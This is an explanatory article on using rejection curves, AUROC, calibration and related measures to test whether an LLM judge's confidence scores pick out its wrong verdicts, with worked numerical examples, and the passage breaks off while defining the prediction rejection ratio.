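# Rejection curves as a test of whether an LLM judge's uncertainty identifies its own errors

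## LLM judges, their confidence and the question of their errors

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text written by other language models. Its most common task is to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Many judges also return a confidence score for each verdict, and a rejection curve tests that score. The evaluator starts with verdicts already marked right or wrong, removes them in order from least to most confident, and tracks the accuracy of those that remain. If the score helps identify the judge's errors, accuracy should rise as the low-confidence verdicts are removed.

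### Comparing two answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave the judge a question and two answers, and asked it to pick the better answer or declare a tie. In one example, a user asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then how this affects daily life. One chatbot replied with three near-identical phrases about the money supply, while the other explained what may happen to interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, as the judge, chose the second and wrote a short justification. Judges can also grade a single answer on a numerical scale. In pairwise judging, the unit is one comparison, in which the judge gives one verdict on two answers to the same prompt.

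An LLM judge's verdict can come with a confidence figure. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a judge compares two answers to a request for a unique trait of the raccoon. Answer A describes the animal's black mask. Answer B states that raccoons can open and close their eyes while their eyes are closed. The judge picks A with a confidence of 88.69%. In the paper's experiments, confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the token (a word or piece of a word) that expresses the verdict, though there are other ways to measure it.

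Evaluators turned to LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when many quite different answers would be good. LLM judges now rank models on benchmarks and leaderboards. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also describes their use in training, where a judge's preferences act as the reward, and in answering, where a judge selects the best of several candidate responses.

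A modest rate of systematic error can do damage in all these roles. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) points to reward judges that favour long answers and so train models to write longer ones, and to leaderboards where two closely matched models swap ranks because the judge favours whichever answer comes first. Checking a million verdicts by hand for such errors is impractical.

### Marking a verdict right or wrong

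An evaluator decides whether a verdict is wrong by checking it against a reference label, which is the verdict the evaluator treats as right for that comparison. Accuracy is the share of comparisons on which the verdict and label match. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the same calculation "percentage agreement", with human annotators supplying the labels, though the two names suit different kinds of label.

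Many labels record what people preferred. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the response they like better. Other datasets collect several ratings per comparison, and *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) takes the majority choice as the label. Scoring a judge against such labels measures its agreement with the raters, although the labels are commonly called "ground truth", as the Arena votes are in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

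How much this matters depends on how much people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human experts on 85% of non-tied votes, while the experts matched each other on 81%. When they showed GPT-4's judgements to raters who had disagreed with it, the raters found them reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. So a fair number of the judge's "errors" were only disagreements with one reasonable person.

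Some comparisons have no right answer. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 LLM judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. On one pair, two replies to a request for a home workout, 19 of the judges split 8 to 11. All 19 found the same response more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful, but they differed over which quality should count for more. Seven human raters showed much the same pattern on 21 pairs that Cao and colleagues had picked because models disagreed on them, and any two raters chose the same winner only 57.6% of the time. Those pairs are unusually contentious, but they make it hard to count every mismatch with a preference label as an error.

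Labels in mathematics, code and similar fields can measure correctness instead, because a program or an answer key settles the matter. JudgeBench is a set of 350 comparisons of this kind, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tan and colleagues built it in steps:

1. They sampled several responses to each hard question from a single model, GPT-4o.
2. They checked each response against the known answer or with test code.
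3. They discarded the questions on which every response was right or every response was wrong.
4. They paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the questions that were left.

Using one model for both responses keeps the style similar, so the judge cannot simply recognise the better writer. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdsourced preferences are a poor guide on such material, since people under time pressure may choose the longer or more plausible answer over the correct one. When they published the benchmark, GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance as a judge, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

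A correctness label records which response reached the right result, but not whether that response was also clearer or better argued.

The same judge outputs can also produce different accuracy figures, depending on how they are scored. Judges sometimes change their verdict when the two answers swap places, so evaluators often run each comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues treated an inconsistent pair of verdicts as a tie, while Tan and colleagues counted it as wrong, reasoning that the judge was guessing.

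### Accuracy, calibration and error ranking

Given verdicts, confidence figures and reference labels, an evaluator can ask three separate things about a judge.

- **Accuracy:** how often is the judge right?
- **Calibration:** do its stated probabilities match frequencies? Of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right.
- **Error ranking:** do the wrong verdicts sit among the less confident ones?

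The rejection curve tests error ranking. A judge can be accurate or well calibrated and still rank its errors poorly, as an invented example shows. Two judges each give verdicts on ten comparisons. Both are right on eight, and both return the same ten confidence values.

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
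| Judge 1 | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Judge 2 | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |

Both judges have 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.83, so neither figure distinguishes them. Suppose an evaluator has time to check two verdicts by hand and picks the two with the lowest confidence. With Judge 1, the evaluator finds both errors, and the remaining eight verdicts are all correct. With Judge 2, the evaluator finds no errors, and the remaining eight verdicts include two, so their accuracy is 75%. That is slightly worse than picking two verdicts at random, which would leave 80% accuracy on average.

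A standard summary of error ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Each judge in the table has eight right verdicts and two wrong ones, which makes 16 right–wrong pairs. For Judge 1, the right verdict has the higher confidence in all 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. For Judge 2, the right verdict has the higher confidence in 8 of the 16, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value for a confidence score that carries no information about errors.

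Real judges differ in the same way, though less starkly. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 88.9% on JudgeBench, but their AUROCs were 0.864 and 0.774, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. The size of that gap is a rough estimate, because an accuracy of 88.9% on 350 comparisons leaves only about 39 errors per judge.

Calibration also may not show how well a judge's confidence ranks its errors. A judge that gave every verdict a confidence of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence would be the same whether it was right or wrong. Jung and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when they used two methods to obtain confidence for the same GPT-4-turbo verdicts. Accuracy was 0.724 under both, and the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy was almost the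 same, at 0.217 and 0.215. But the AUROCs were 0.642 and 0.550, so the first method gave some help in finding the errors and the second gave very little.

### Confidence as an ordering

Only the order of the confidence values matters for error ranking. Squaring every value in the table would ruin the calibration of both judges but leave their AUROCs unchanged, because the verdicts would stay in the same order.

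This is why some researchers instead use an uncertainty score, which is higher when the judge is less sure. Jung and colleagues accept a verdict when its confidence is at or above a threshold, and Badshah and colleagues accept one when its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. Both rules accept the verdicts the judge is most sure of. Badshah and colleagues' score is an entropy, which measures how evenly the judge's probability is divided between the two answers. A 90–10 division gives about 0.33 and a 60–40 division about 0.67. Ranking comparisons from low entropy to high gives the same order as ranking them from high to low by the probability of the judge's more likely answer.

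An uncertainty score can help identify a judge's errors without being a probability of error. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, compute a risk score for the majority vote of a panel of judges and use it only to rank items for automatic acceptance or human review. A score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of error. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, the majority vote was wrong on 34% of all comparisons, but on only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

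High confidence alone also reveals little. Xie and colleagues found that average confidence on one set of comparisons ranged from 0.70 for GPT-4o to 0.91 for Llama2-70B-Instruct, which was not the stronger model. A judge's confidence helps identify its errors only if it is lower on the verdicts the judge gets wrong than on those it gets right.

An LLM judge's confidence sometimes fails to distinguish its correct judgements from its errors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a test in which four LLMs compared pairs of search results for relevance. Their average confidence was almost the same for correct and incorrect judgements. Li and colleagues found that confidence separated the two much better in JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for its possible verdicts and no text. Over 4,850 judgements, some pairwise and some on single answers, JEV was right on 55.1% of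 those with confidence below 0.6 and on 97.8% of those with confidence of 1.

### Sending doubtful verdicts elsewhere

Ranking verdicts by their likelihood of error is useful because the judge's confidence is available even when there is no reference label to show which verdicts are wrong. If earlier tests on labelled comparisons showed that low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often, an evaluator can accept the confident verdicts and pass the others to a person or to a stronger, more expensive judge. Accuracy alone cannot guide that choice because it describes the whole set of verdicts, not individual ones.

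Li and colleagues used JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. JEV costs about 4 cents per thousand judgements, and GPT-6 about $12. On 1,610 comparisons, they accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9, a threshold fixed beforehand, and sent the remaining 31.5% to GPT-6. Those comparisons contained 85% of JEV's errors, whereas a random selection of the same size would have contained about 31.5%. The combined system was right on 93.4% of the comparisons, against 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and it cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every comparison.

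When the labels record preferences, a person who reviews a doubtful verdict adds one more opinion, which others may not share. A reviewer comparing two decent travel posts cannot work out the right answer as they could for a mathematics problem. Low confidence may then be a sign that people disagree about the comparison, which a single reviewer cannot resolve. Several raters might at least show how divided people are.

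Escalation also misses confident errors, the wrong verdicts that a judge gives with high confidence, because high-confidence verdicts are not escalated. Adding more judges does not necessarily expose these errors. Ba and colleagues warn that models with similar training data and habits may agree for the same wrong reason, so that a near-unanimous panel looks safe when it is not. A stronger second judge can also share the first one's mistakes. JEV made 75 errors on JudgeBench when it saw each pair once, and GPT-6 made 15 of the same errors, so escalating those 15 comparisons to GPT-6 would not have corrected them.

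## How a rejection curve is built

Building a rejection curve requires two numbers for each comparison: the judge's confidence in its verdict, and a 1 or 0 that records whether the verdict matched the reference label. Each point on the curve is the average of the 1s and 0s for a different set of verdicts. The judge does not run again, and its verdicts do not change.

### The procedure

1. Run the judge on a set of labelled comparisons and record one verdict and one confidence value for each.
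2. Mark each verdict 1 if it matches the reference label and 0 if it does not.
3. Sort the comparisons by confidence, lowest first.
4. Compute the accuracy of the whole set. This is the first point of the curve, at a rejection rate of 0.
5. Remove the comparison with the lowest confidence and compute the accuracy of the rest.
6. Repeat step 5 until one comparison is left, and plot each accuracy against the share removed so far.

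If the judge comes with an uncertainty score instead of a confidence value, the highest scores go first.

Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, a method for measuring the uncertainty of several vision-language models together, give the calculation as a formula. In slightly different notation, number the N comparisons from least to most confident, and let c₁, c₂, …, c_N be their marks. After the evaluator has removed the first k, the retained accuracy is

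A_k = (c_{k+1} + c_{k+2} + … + c_N) / (N − k), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

and the rejection rate is k/N. A program can compute all the points in one pass by starting with the most confident verdict, adding the others one at a time and keeping a running count of the right ones.

Each comparison should enter the list once, so if the judge compared a pair of answers in both orders, the evaluator has to combine the two results first. Badshah and colleagues average the judge's probability for an answer over the two orders, then take both the verdict and the uncertainty score from that average. They leave out comparisons that the human raters called a tie, because a judge that must choose A or B cannot match a tie.

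The score can come from outside the judge. In *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting the errors of language models, a separate program called an assessor estimates the chance that a model will answer a question correctly before the model sees the question. The curve then describes the model and the assessor as a pair. An evaluator can also test several scores on the same set of verdicts. The curves will all start at the same height because the accuracy before any removal does not depend on the score. Badshah and colleagues, for example, took two confidence scores for each verdict of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. One was the probability of the verdict token, and the other was a number the judge wrote when asked how sure it was. On MT-Bench, both curves would start at 0.731.

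### Ten comparisons worked through

Suppose a judge gives these ten verdicts, of which seven are right.

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With nothing removed, accuracy is 7/10, or 0.70. The evaluator first removes the verdict at 0.55, which is wrong, so accuracy rises to 7/9, or 0.78. The next verdict, at 0.60, is right, so removing it lowers accuracy to 6/8, or 0.75. The table continues this way and also shows the reverse order, in which the evaluator removes the surest verdicts first.

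| Removed | Rejection rate | Least-confident-first | Most-confident-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
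| 8 | 0.8 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0/1 = 0.00 |

The standard curve rises from 0.70 to 1.00, with dips on the way. It reaches 1.00 only after six removals because one of the three errors has a fairly high confidence of 0.85, and the evaluator has to remove three correct verdicts with lower confidence before removing that error.

### The effect of a single removal

The size of each rise or dip follows from a short calculation. Suppose n verdicts remain and their accuracy is a, so that na of them are right. The evaluator removes one verdict with mark c. The new accuracy is (na − c)/(n − 1), and the change is

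(na − c)/(n − 1) − a = (a − c)/(n − 1)

Removing a wrong verdict (c = 0) therefore raises accuracy by a/(n − 1), and removing a right one (c = 1) lowers it by (1 − a)/(n − 1). In the first step of the example, a is 0.70 and n is 10, so removing the error at 0.55 raises accuracy by 0.70/9, or about 0.08. Removing a right verdict instead would have lowered it by 0.30/9, or about 0.03. When accuracy is above one half, removing an error raises the curve by more than removing a right verdict lowers it.

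A rejection curve can rise even when most of the removed verdicts are right. If the n remaining verdicts have accuracy a, and the next one to be removed has probability p of being right, the expected change in accuracy is (a − p)/(n − 1), which is positive whenever p is below a. For example, if a judge's remaining verdicts are 90% accurate, removing verdicts that are right 80% of the time will raise the curve, even though four out of five of the removed verdicts are right.

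The divisor n − 1 makes the steps larger towards the right of the plot, where fewer verdicts remain. On a set of 350 comparisons with 90% accuracy, removing one error at the start adds about 0.26 percentage points to accuracy. When ten verdicts remain and nine are right, removing the error adds 10 points. Badshah and colleagues describe the same difficulty in setting a threshold. When the judge accepts few verdicts, the small denominator makes the error rate among them unstable.

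### One curve determines the other

At any point in the procedure, the evaluator has split the comparisons into a removed part and a retained part. The right verdicts in the two parts add up to the right verdicts in the whole set. If A is the overall accuracy, r the rejection rate, A(r) the accuracy of the retained part and D(r) the accuracy of the removed part, then

A = r · D(r) + (1 − r) · A(r)

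Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies of the removed and retained verdicts, weighted by each group's share of the total. After three removals in the example, one of the three removed verdicts is right and six of the seven retained verdicts are right, so overall accuracy is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.70.

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies of the retained and removed verdicts, weighted by the share of verdicts in each group. A reader can therefore calculate the accuracy of the removed verdicts when a source gives only the overall and retained figures. For the panel of judges that Ba and colleagues tested, error rates of 34% overall and 19.5% on the lower-risk half imply an error rate of about 48.5% on the other half, which is close to that of a coin toss.

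The same identity links the two removal orders. Removing the three least confident verdicts leaves the top seven, and removing the seven most confident leaves the bottom three. The accuracy of those bottom three is both D(0.3) in the standard order and the retained accuracy at a rejection rate of 0.7 in the reverse order. Writing B for the curve of the reverse order,

B(1 − r) = (A − (1 − r) · A(r)) / r

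for any r above 0 and below 1. In the example, A(0.6) is 1.00, so B(0.4) is (0.70 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.50, as in the table. An evaluator who has one full curve can calculate the other without going back to the verdicts, and plotting both adds no new evidence.

The reverse curve can still make the accuracy of the few least confident verdicts easier to see, because its right-hand end covers only those verdicts. The standard curve includes them only at its left-hand end, mixed with all the others. If A(r) is above the overall accuracy, B(1 − r) must be below it. For example, if A(0.3) is above the overall accuracy, B(0.7) must be below it. At the same rejection rate, however, both curves can be above the overall accuracy. This happens at low rates when errors are common among both the least and the most confident verdicts, because both curves then start by rejecting a group with many errors.

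### Tied scores

Step 5 assumes that one comparison has the lowest confidence, but several often share it. Scores based on votes produce many ties. Badshah and colleagues test a method that asks the judge to give a verdict as each of five simulated annotators and uses the share who agree with the majority as the confidence. With five votes and two possible answers, that share can only be 3/5, 4/5 or 5/5, so thousands of comparisons would fall into three groups. Token probabilities can also tie when many round to 1.

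The order within a tied group can change the curve. Suppose the three least confident verdicts in the example, two wrong and one right, all had a confidence of 0.60. If a wrong one comes first in the file, accuracy after one removal is 7/9, or 0.78. If the right one comes first, it is 6/9, or 0.67. Both orders give 6/7 once all three are removed. The difference before that point comes only from the order of the file, and it can be systematic, for instance if the file lists all the mathematics questions before the coding questions.

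One solution is to remove tied comparisons together and plot a point only after the whole group is gone. A confidence threshold does this automatically because it can't split a group with equal confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) keeps a prediction if its confidence is at or above the threshold, while *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) keeps it only if its confidence is above the threshold. If a group is tied at 0.60 and the threshold is also 0.60, the first rule keeps the whole group and the second rejects it.

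The other solution is to average over all possible orders within the tied group. If n verdicts with accuracy a remain before any of the group is removed, and the group's own accuracy is q, the expected retained accuracy after removing j of its verdicts is (na − jq)/(n − j). In the example, this gives 0.74 after one removal, 0.79 after two and 0.86 after three. A straight line from 0.70 to 0.86 passes slightly above the two middle values, so drawing one across a large tied group can make the curve look a little better than it is.

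Yu and colleagues count ties as half when they compute AUROC, but they define the rejection curve by sorting on score and give no rule for ties. An evaluator who uses their definition should add a rule for ties and report it.

### Origins in pattern recognition

The practice of withholding doubtful decisions goes back to research on machines that read printed characters. Chow proposed letting a recognition system reject a pattern instead of classifying it in 1957, and analysed this option in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The analysis assumes an ideal system that has the exact probability of every possible answer. The system rejects a pattern when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds a threshold t. Lowering t slightly rejects a few more patterns, and a fraction t of those would have been errors. The first rejections therefore remove the most errors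 per pattern rejected, and later ones remove fewer. With only two possible answers, at most half of even the first patterns rejected would have been errors, because the better answer always has a probability of at least one half.

Chow could also calculate the error rate from exact probabilities, without checking any answers. An LLM judge's probabilities may be off, so its rejection curve uses accuracy measured against labels. In the example above, the judge's average confidence of 0.796 suggests an accuracy of about 80%, but its accuracy against the labels is 70%.

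Chow's curve also differs in counting errors as a share of all patterns, including the rejected ones. That share cannot rise as more patterns are rejected, because rejecting a pattern never adds an error. If the ordering is poor, Chow's error rate improves slowly, whereas retained accuracy can fall. In the example, rejecting the correct verdict at 0.60 lowers retained accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75 but leaves Chow's error rate at two out of ten.

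The term "rejection curve" had spread to language processing by 2000. In *Coaxing Confidences from an Old Friend*, Florian, Henderson and Ngai compared three systems that divide sentences into phrases by giving each word a tag. They sorted the words by the entropy of the tag probabilities, rejected those with the highest entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. This is the procedure described above, applied to words instead of comparisons. They drew a second set of curves by varying a threshold on the probability of the most likely tag. Such a threshold can be applied to each new word as it arrives, without sorting a batch.

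Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, gave the curve its other common name and formally defined it as a classifier's accuracy as a function of its rejection rate. They worked on medical diagnosis from gene activity, where a doctor may prefer no prediction to an unreliable one. They asked whether the best classifier without rejection is also the best with it, and found that it often is not. On one synthetic dataset, a support vector machine started at about 87% accuracy and a random forest at 85%, but the forest was ahead once each had rejected half of the cases. They varied the rejection region in steps of 0.2%. On a benchmark of 350 comparisons, removing a single comparison already rejects 0.29% of the set, so an evaluator can plot the accuracy after every removal.

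### Risk-coverage curves

Much of the machine-learning literature shows the same information in terms of what remains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage as the share of cases that a classifier accepts, and risk as its average loss on those cases. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the conversion is

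coverage = 1 − rejection rate

risk = 1 − retained accuracy

Each point (r, A(r)) of the rejection curve becomes the point (1 − r, 1 − A(r)) of the risk-coverage curve, which rotates the plot by 180 degrees. In the example, the starting point, with a rejection rate of 0 and an accuracy of 0.70, moves to a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.30. The point with a rejection rate of 0.6 and an accuracy of 1.00 moves to a coverage of 0.4 and a risk of 0.

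Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to neural networks that classify images. One network was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With a threshold meant to keep errors below 1%, it accepted 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On a rejection curve, this result would be a point at a rejection rate of 21.4% and a retained accuracy of 99.1%.

Axes and vocabulary vary between papers, so a reader has to check both. Geifman and El-Yaniv plot risk against coverage, but El-Yaniv and Wiener put risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical. Pugnana and colleagues call the share of accepted answers that are wrong the "selective error rate", while Badshah and colleagues call it the "false discovery rate". The conversion above requires every verdict to be either right or wrong. If an evaluator gives half credit for a tie, risk is still the average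 loss, but it no longer equals one minus the share of right verdicts.

### The point at 100% rejection

The procedure stops with one verdict left, but many published curves continue to the top right corner of the plot, where accuracy and the rejection rate are both 100%. Nadeem and colleagues state that all accuracy-rejection curves reach this point, and Pacchiardi and colleagues repeat this. The endpoint is a convention, because with no verdicts left the accuracy formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

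The reasoning behind the convention is that a judge makes no mistakes if it returns no verdicts. El-Yaniv and Wiener similarly remark that a classifier trivially achieves zero risk by rejecting everything, although they divide risk by coverage, so it is undefined at that point too. The reasoning does work for Chow's error rate, which is a share of all patterns and is therefore zero when the system rejects them all. Retained accuracy has no such natural endpoint, because a judge that returns no verdicts gets nothing right either, and one could defend an endpoint of 0% just as well.

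The extra segment is too short to notice on a curve with a point for every removal from a large set, but it can mislead on small sets and coarse plots. The most-confident-first curve in the example ends at 0.00 after nine removals, and the convention would add a line from there straight up to 1.00. A plot with one point for every 10% of rejections has the same problem whatever the size of the set. If retained accuracy is 0.80 at a rejection rate of 90%, the line climbs to 1.00 over the last tenth of the plot, even if the evaluator removed verdicts at random. The added segment also changes the area under the curve, which Yu and colleagues avoid by computing the area only up to the last point at which a verdict remains.

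## What a well-behaved curve looks like and how it is scored

An informative confidence score should produce a rising curve. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) states this expectation for classifiers in general. How steeply a good curve rises depends on where it starts, so evaluators compare the curve with two reference curves that start at the same height, one for a score with no information and one for a score with perfect information.

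### Random and oracle curves

If the confidence values were random, removing the lowest ones would remove verdicts at random. The remaining verdicts would have the same expected accuracy as the whole set, so the expected curve would be a horizontal line at the starting accuracy A. The curve for a single random order would still vary around that line. For the ten comparisons in the worked example, the average over all orders is 0.70 at every rejection rate, but each individual curve ends at either 0 or 1 because only one verdict is left.

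The oracle curve comes from removing every wrong verdict before any right one. Until the rejection rate r reaches 1 − A, all the right verdicts are still there, while the retained set has shrunk to a share 1 − r of the original. Retained accuracy is therefore

A_oracle(r) = min(1, A/(1 − r))

For A = 0.70, this gives 0.78 at a rejection rate of 0.1, 0.88 at 0.2, and 1 from 0.3 onwards. No other order can produce a higher curve at any rejection rate, because no order can retain more correct verdicts than the judge made.

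Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plot a real curve beside its oracle in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Their network sorted photographs into 100 classes and was right on about 71% of them. After the less confident half was rejected, it was right on about 94% of the rest. The oracle curve reaches 100% once 29% are rejected. They call it optimal "in hindsight", since drawing it requires the labels.

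### When retained accuracy rises

The rule for the effect of a single removal also gives the slope of the curve on a very large set. Let m(r) be the accuracy of the verdicts at the threshold, meaning those next in line for removal at rejection rate r. Retained accuracy is the average of m over everything from r upwards:

A(r) = (1/(1 − r)) ∫ m(u) du, with u running from r to 1

Differentiating gives

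A′(r) = (A(r) − m(r))/(1 − r)

The curve rises exactly where verdicts at the threshold are less accurate than those above it, and falls where they are more accurate.

If confidence is calibrated, the curve cannot fall. Verdicts with confidence equal to the threshold c are right with frequency c, and those above it are right at least that often, so rejecting the verdicts at the threshold cannot lower the accuracy of those that remain. The curve stays level if every verdict has the same confidence.

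*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on abstention in scientific reasoning, proves the same result from a weaker condition than full calibration. This condition, "rank-calibration", requires only that less confident predictions have an expected error at least as high as that of more confident ones. A judge that was right on 80% of its verdicts at 0.99 confidence and 70% of those at 0.90 would be badly overconfident, but this part of its curve would still rise.

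Even rank-calibration is stricter than a well-behaved curve requires. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives the exact condition, "no inversion zones", which requires that for any two thresholds, the verdicts between them are no more accurate than all the verdicts above the higher one taken together. Suppose a judge's verdicts fall into three equal bands of confidence, with accuracies of 70%, 65% and 95% from lowest to highest. The lower two bands are in the wrong order, but accuracy still rises from 76.7% overall to 80% when the lowest band is removed, and to 95% when the middle band is removed too. The 70% band does no harm because it is less accurate than the other two combined. An evaluator can look for inversion zones by dividing held-out data into bands of confidence and comparing their accuracies.

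The discussion above applies to a very large population of verdicts. On a finite set, removing a right verdict lowers retained accuracy unless every remaining verdict is right. If the set contains any right verdicts, the only way to avoid dips in the curve is therefore to remove every wrong verdict first, as the oracle does.

These dips are normal even for a calibrated judge, because a curve can rise overall while most of the removed verdicts are right. A well-behaved curve therefore looks jagged when it shows every removal, and only a drop too large to be sampling error needs an explanation.

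### Why a calibrated judge stays below the oracle

The best score available in practice would order verdicts by their probability of being wrong. The oracle uses more information, because it orders them by whether they were actually wrong.

The size of the gap is easy to work out in a simple case. Take a perfectly calibrated judge whose confidence values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so that its overall accuracy is 75%. After the evaluator rejects a share r, the remaining values run from 0.5 + 0.5r to 1, and retained accuracy is their average:

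A(r) = 0.75 + 0.25r

The judge's curve is a straight line from 75% to 100%. The oracle curve starts at the same point and reaches 100% at a rejection rate of 25%, where the judge's curve is at 81%. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are wrong one time in five, and the confidence score can't be used to tell which of them are wrong.

With preference labels, part of this gap may be impossible to close. If 30% of people would prefer the other answer, the label depends partly on who happened to vote, so even a perfect judge could not predict it with certainty.

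### Starting accuracy above and below 50%

Calibration links confidence to accuracy directly. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones and colleagues instead asked what follows from the way confidence is distributed over right and wrong predictions. They gave each prediction a margin, which equals its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here starts at 0, which for a choice between two answers corresponds to a 50–50 split. A threshold τ then keeps the right predictions with margins above τ and the wrong ones with margins below −τ. If F(x) is the share of margins at or below x,

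retained accuracy = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

Their theorem requires the distribution of margins to be symmetric about its mean and "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of F is concave to the left of the mean. The normal distribution meets both conditions. Under these conditions, retained accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if the starting accuracy is at least 50%, and never rises if it is below 50%.

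The reason lies in how fast the two tails shrink. Call the mean μ. By symmetry, the share of margins above τ equals F(2μ − τ), so the ratio of right to wrong predictions among those retained is F(2μ − τ)/F(−τ). Log-concavity means that F shrinks proportionally faster the further left one goes. When μ is positive, which by symmetry means a starting accuracy above 50%, the point −τ lies further left than 2μ − τ. Raising the threshold therefore removes wrong predictions at a faster proportional rate than right ones. When μ is negative, the two points change places and the right predictions disappear faster. (This covers thresholds larger than the distance from μ to zero; lower thresholds need a small extra step.)

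If margins are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy starts at 69%. A threshold of 1 keeps 38% of the predictions and raises accuracy to 82%. If the mean is −0.5 instead, the same threshold still keeps 38% of the predictions, but accuracy drops from 31% to 18%.

If the conditions fail, accuracy that starts above 50% may not keep rising. The Cauchy distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped like the normal, but has much heavier tails and is not left-log-concave. With a centre of 1 and a scale of 1, accuracy starts at 75%, rises to about 78%, then falls to 55% at a threshold of 10, because confident errors are almost as common as confident right answers far out in the tails.

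Jones and colleagues tested classifiers on five datasets of images and text. According to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, average accuracy "reliably increases" as the confidence threshold rises. But on some groups within the data, accuracy fell as the classifiers abstained more.

### Computing AUROC, AUARC and PRR

Comparing many curves by eye is impractical, so researchers reduce each one to a single number. The ten-comparison example, with seven correct verdicts and three errors, is small enough to work through by hand.

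The AUROC compares each of the seven right verdicts with each of the three wrong ones, which gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. The error at a confidence of 0.55 ranks below all seven right verdicts, the error at 0.65 below six, and the error at 0.85 below four. The AUROC is therefore (7 + 6 + 4)/21 = 17/21, or about 0.81.

The AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The simplest version, which *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) uses, is the plain average of retained accuracy over all possible rejection rates:

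AUARC = (A₀ + A₁ + … + A_{N−1})/N

In the example, the ten points add up to 8.718, so the AUARC is 0.872. This is the accuracy to expect if someone picks the rejection rate uniformly at random. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives this interpretation in terms of risk. Papers that plot risk against coverage report the area under that curve, the AURC, which is one minus the AUARC (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), or 0.128 here.

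The prediction rejection ratio places the area on a scale between the two reference curves. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models' answers, defines it as

PRR = (AUC_score − AUC_random)/(AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

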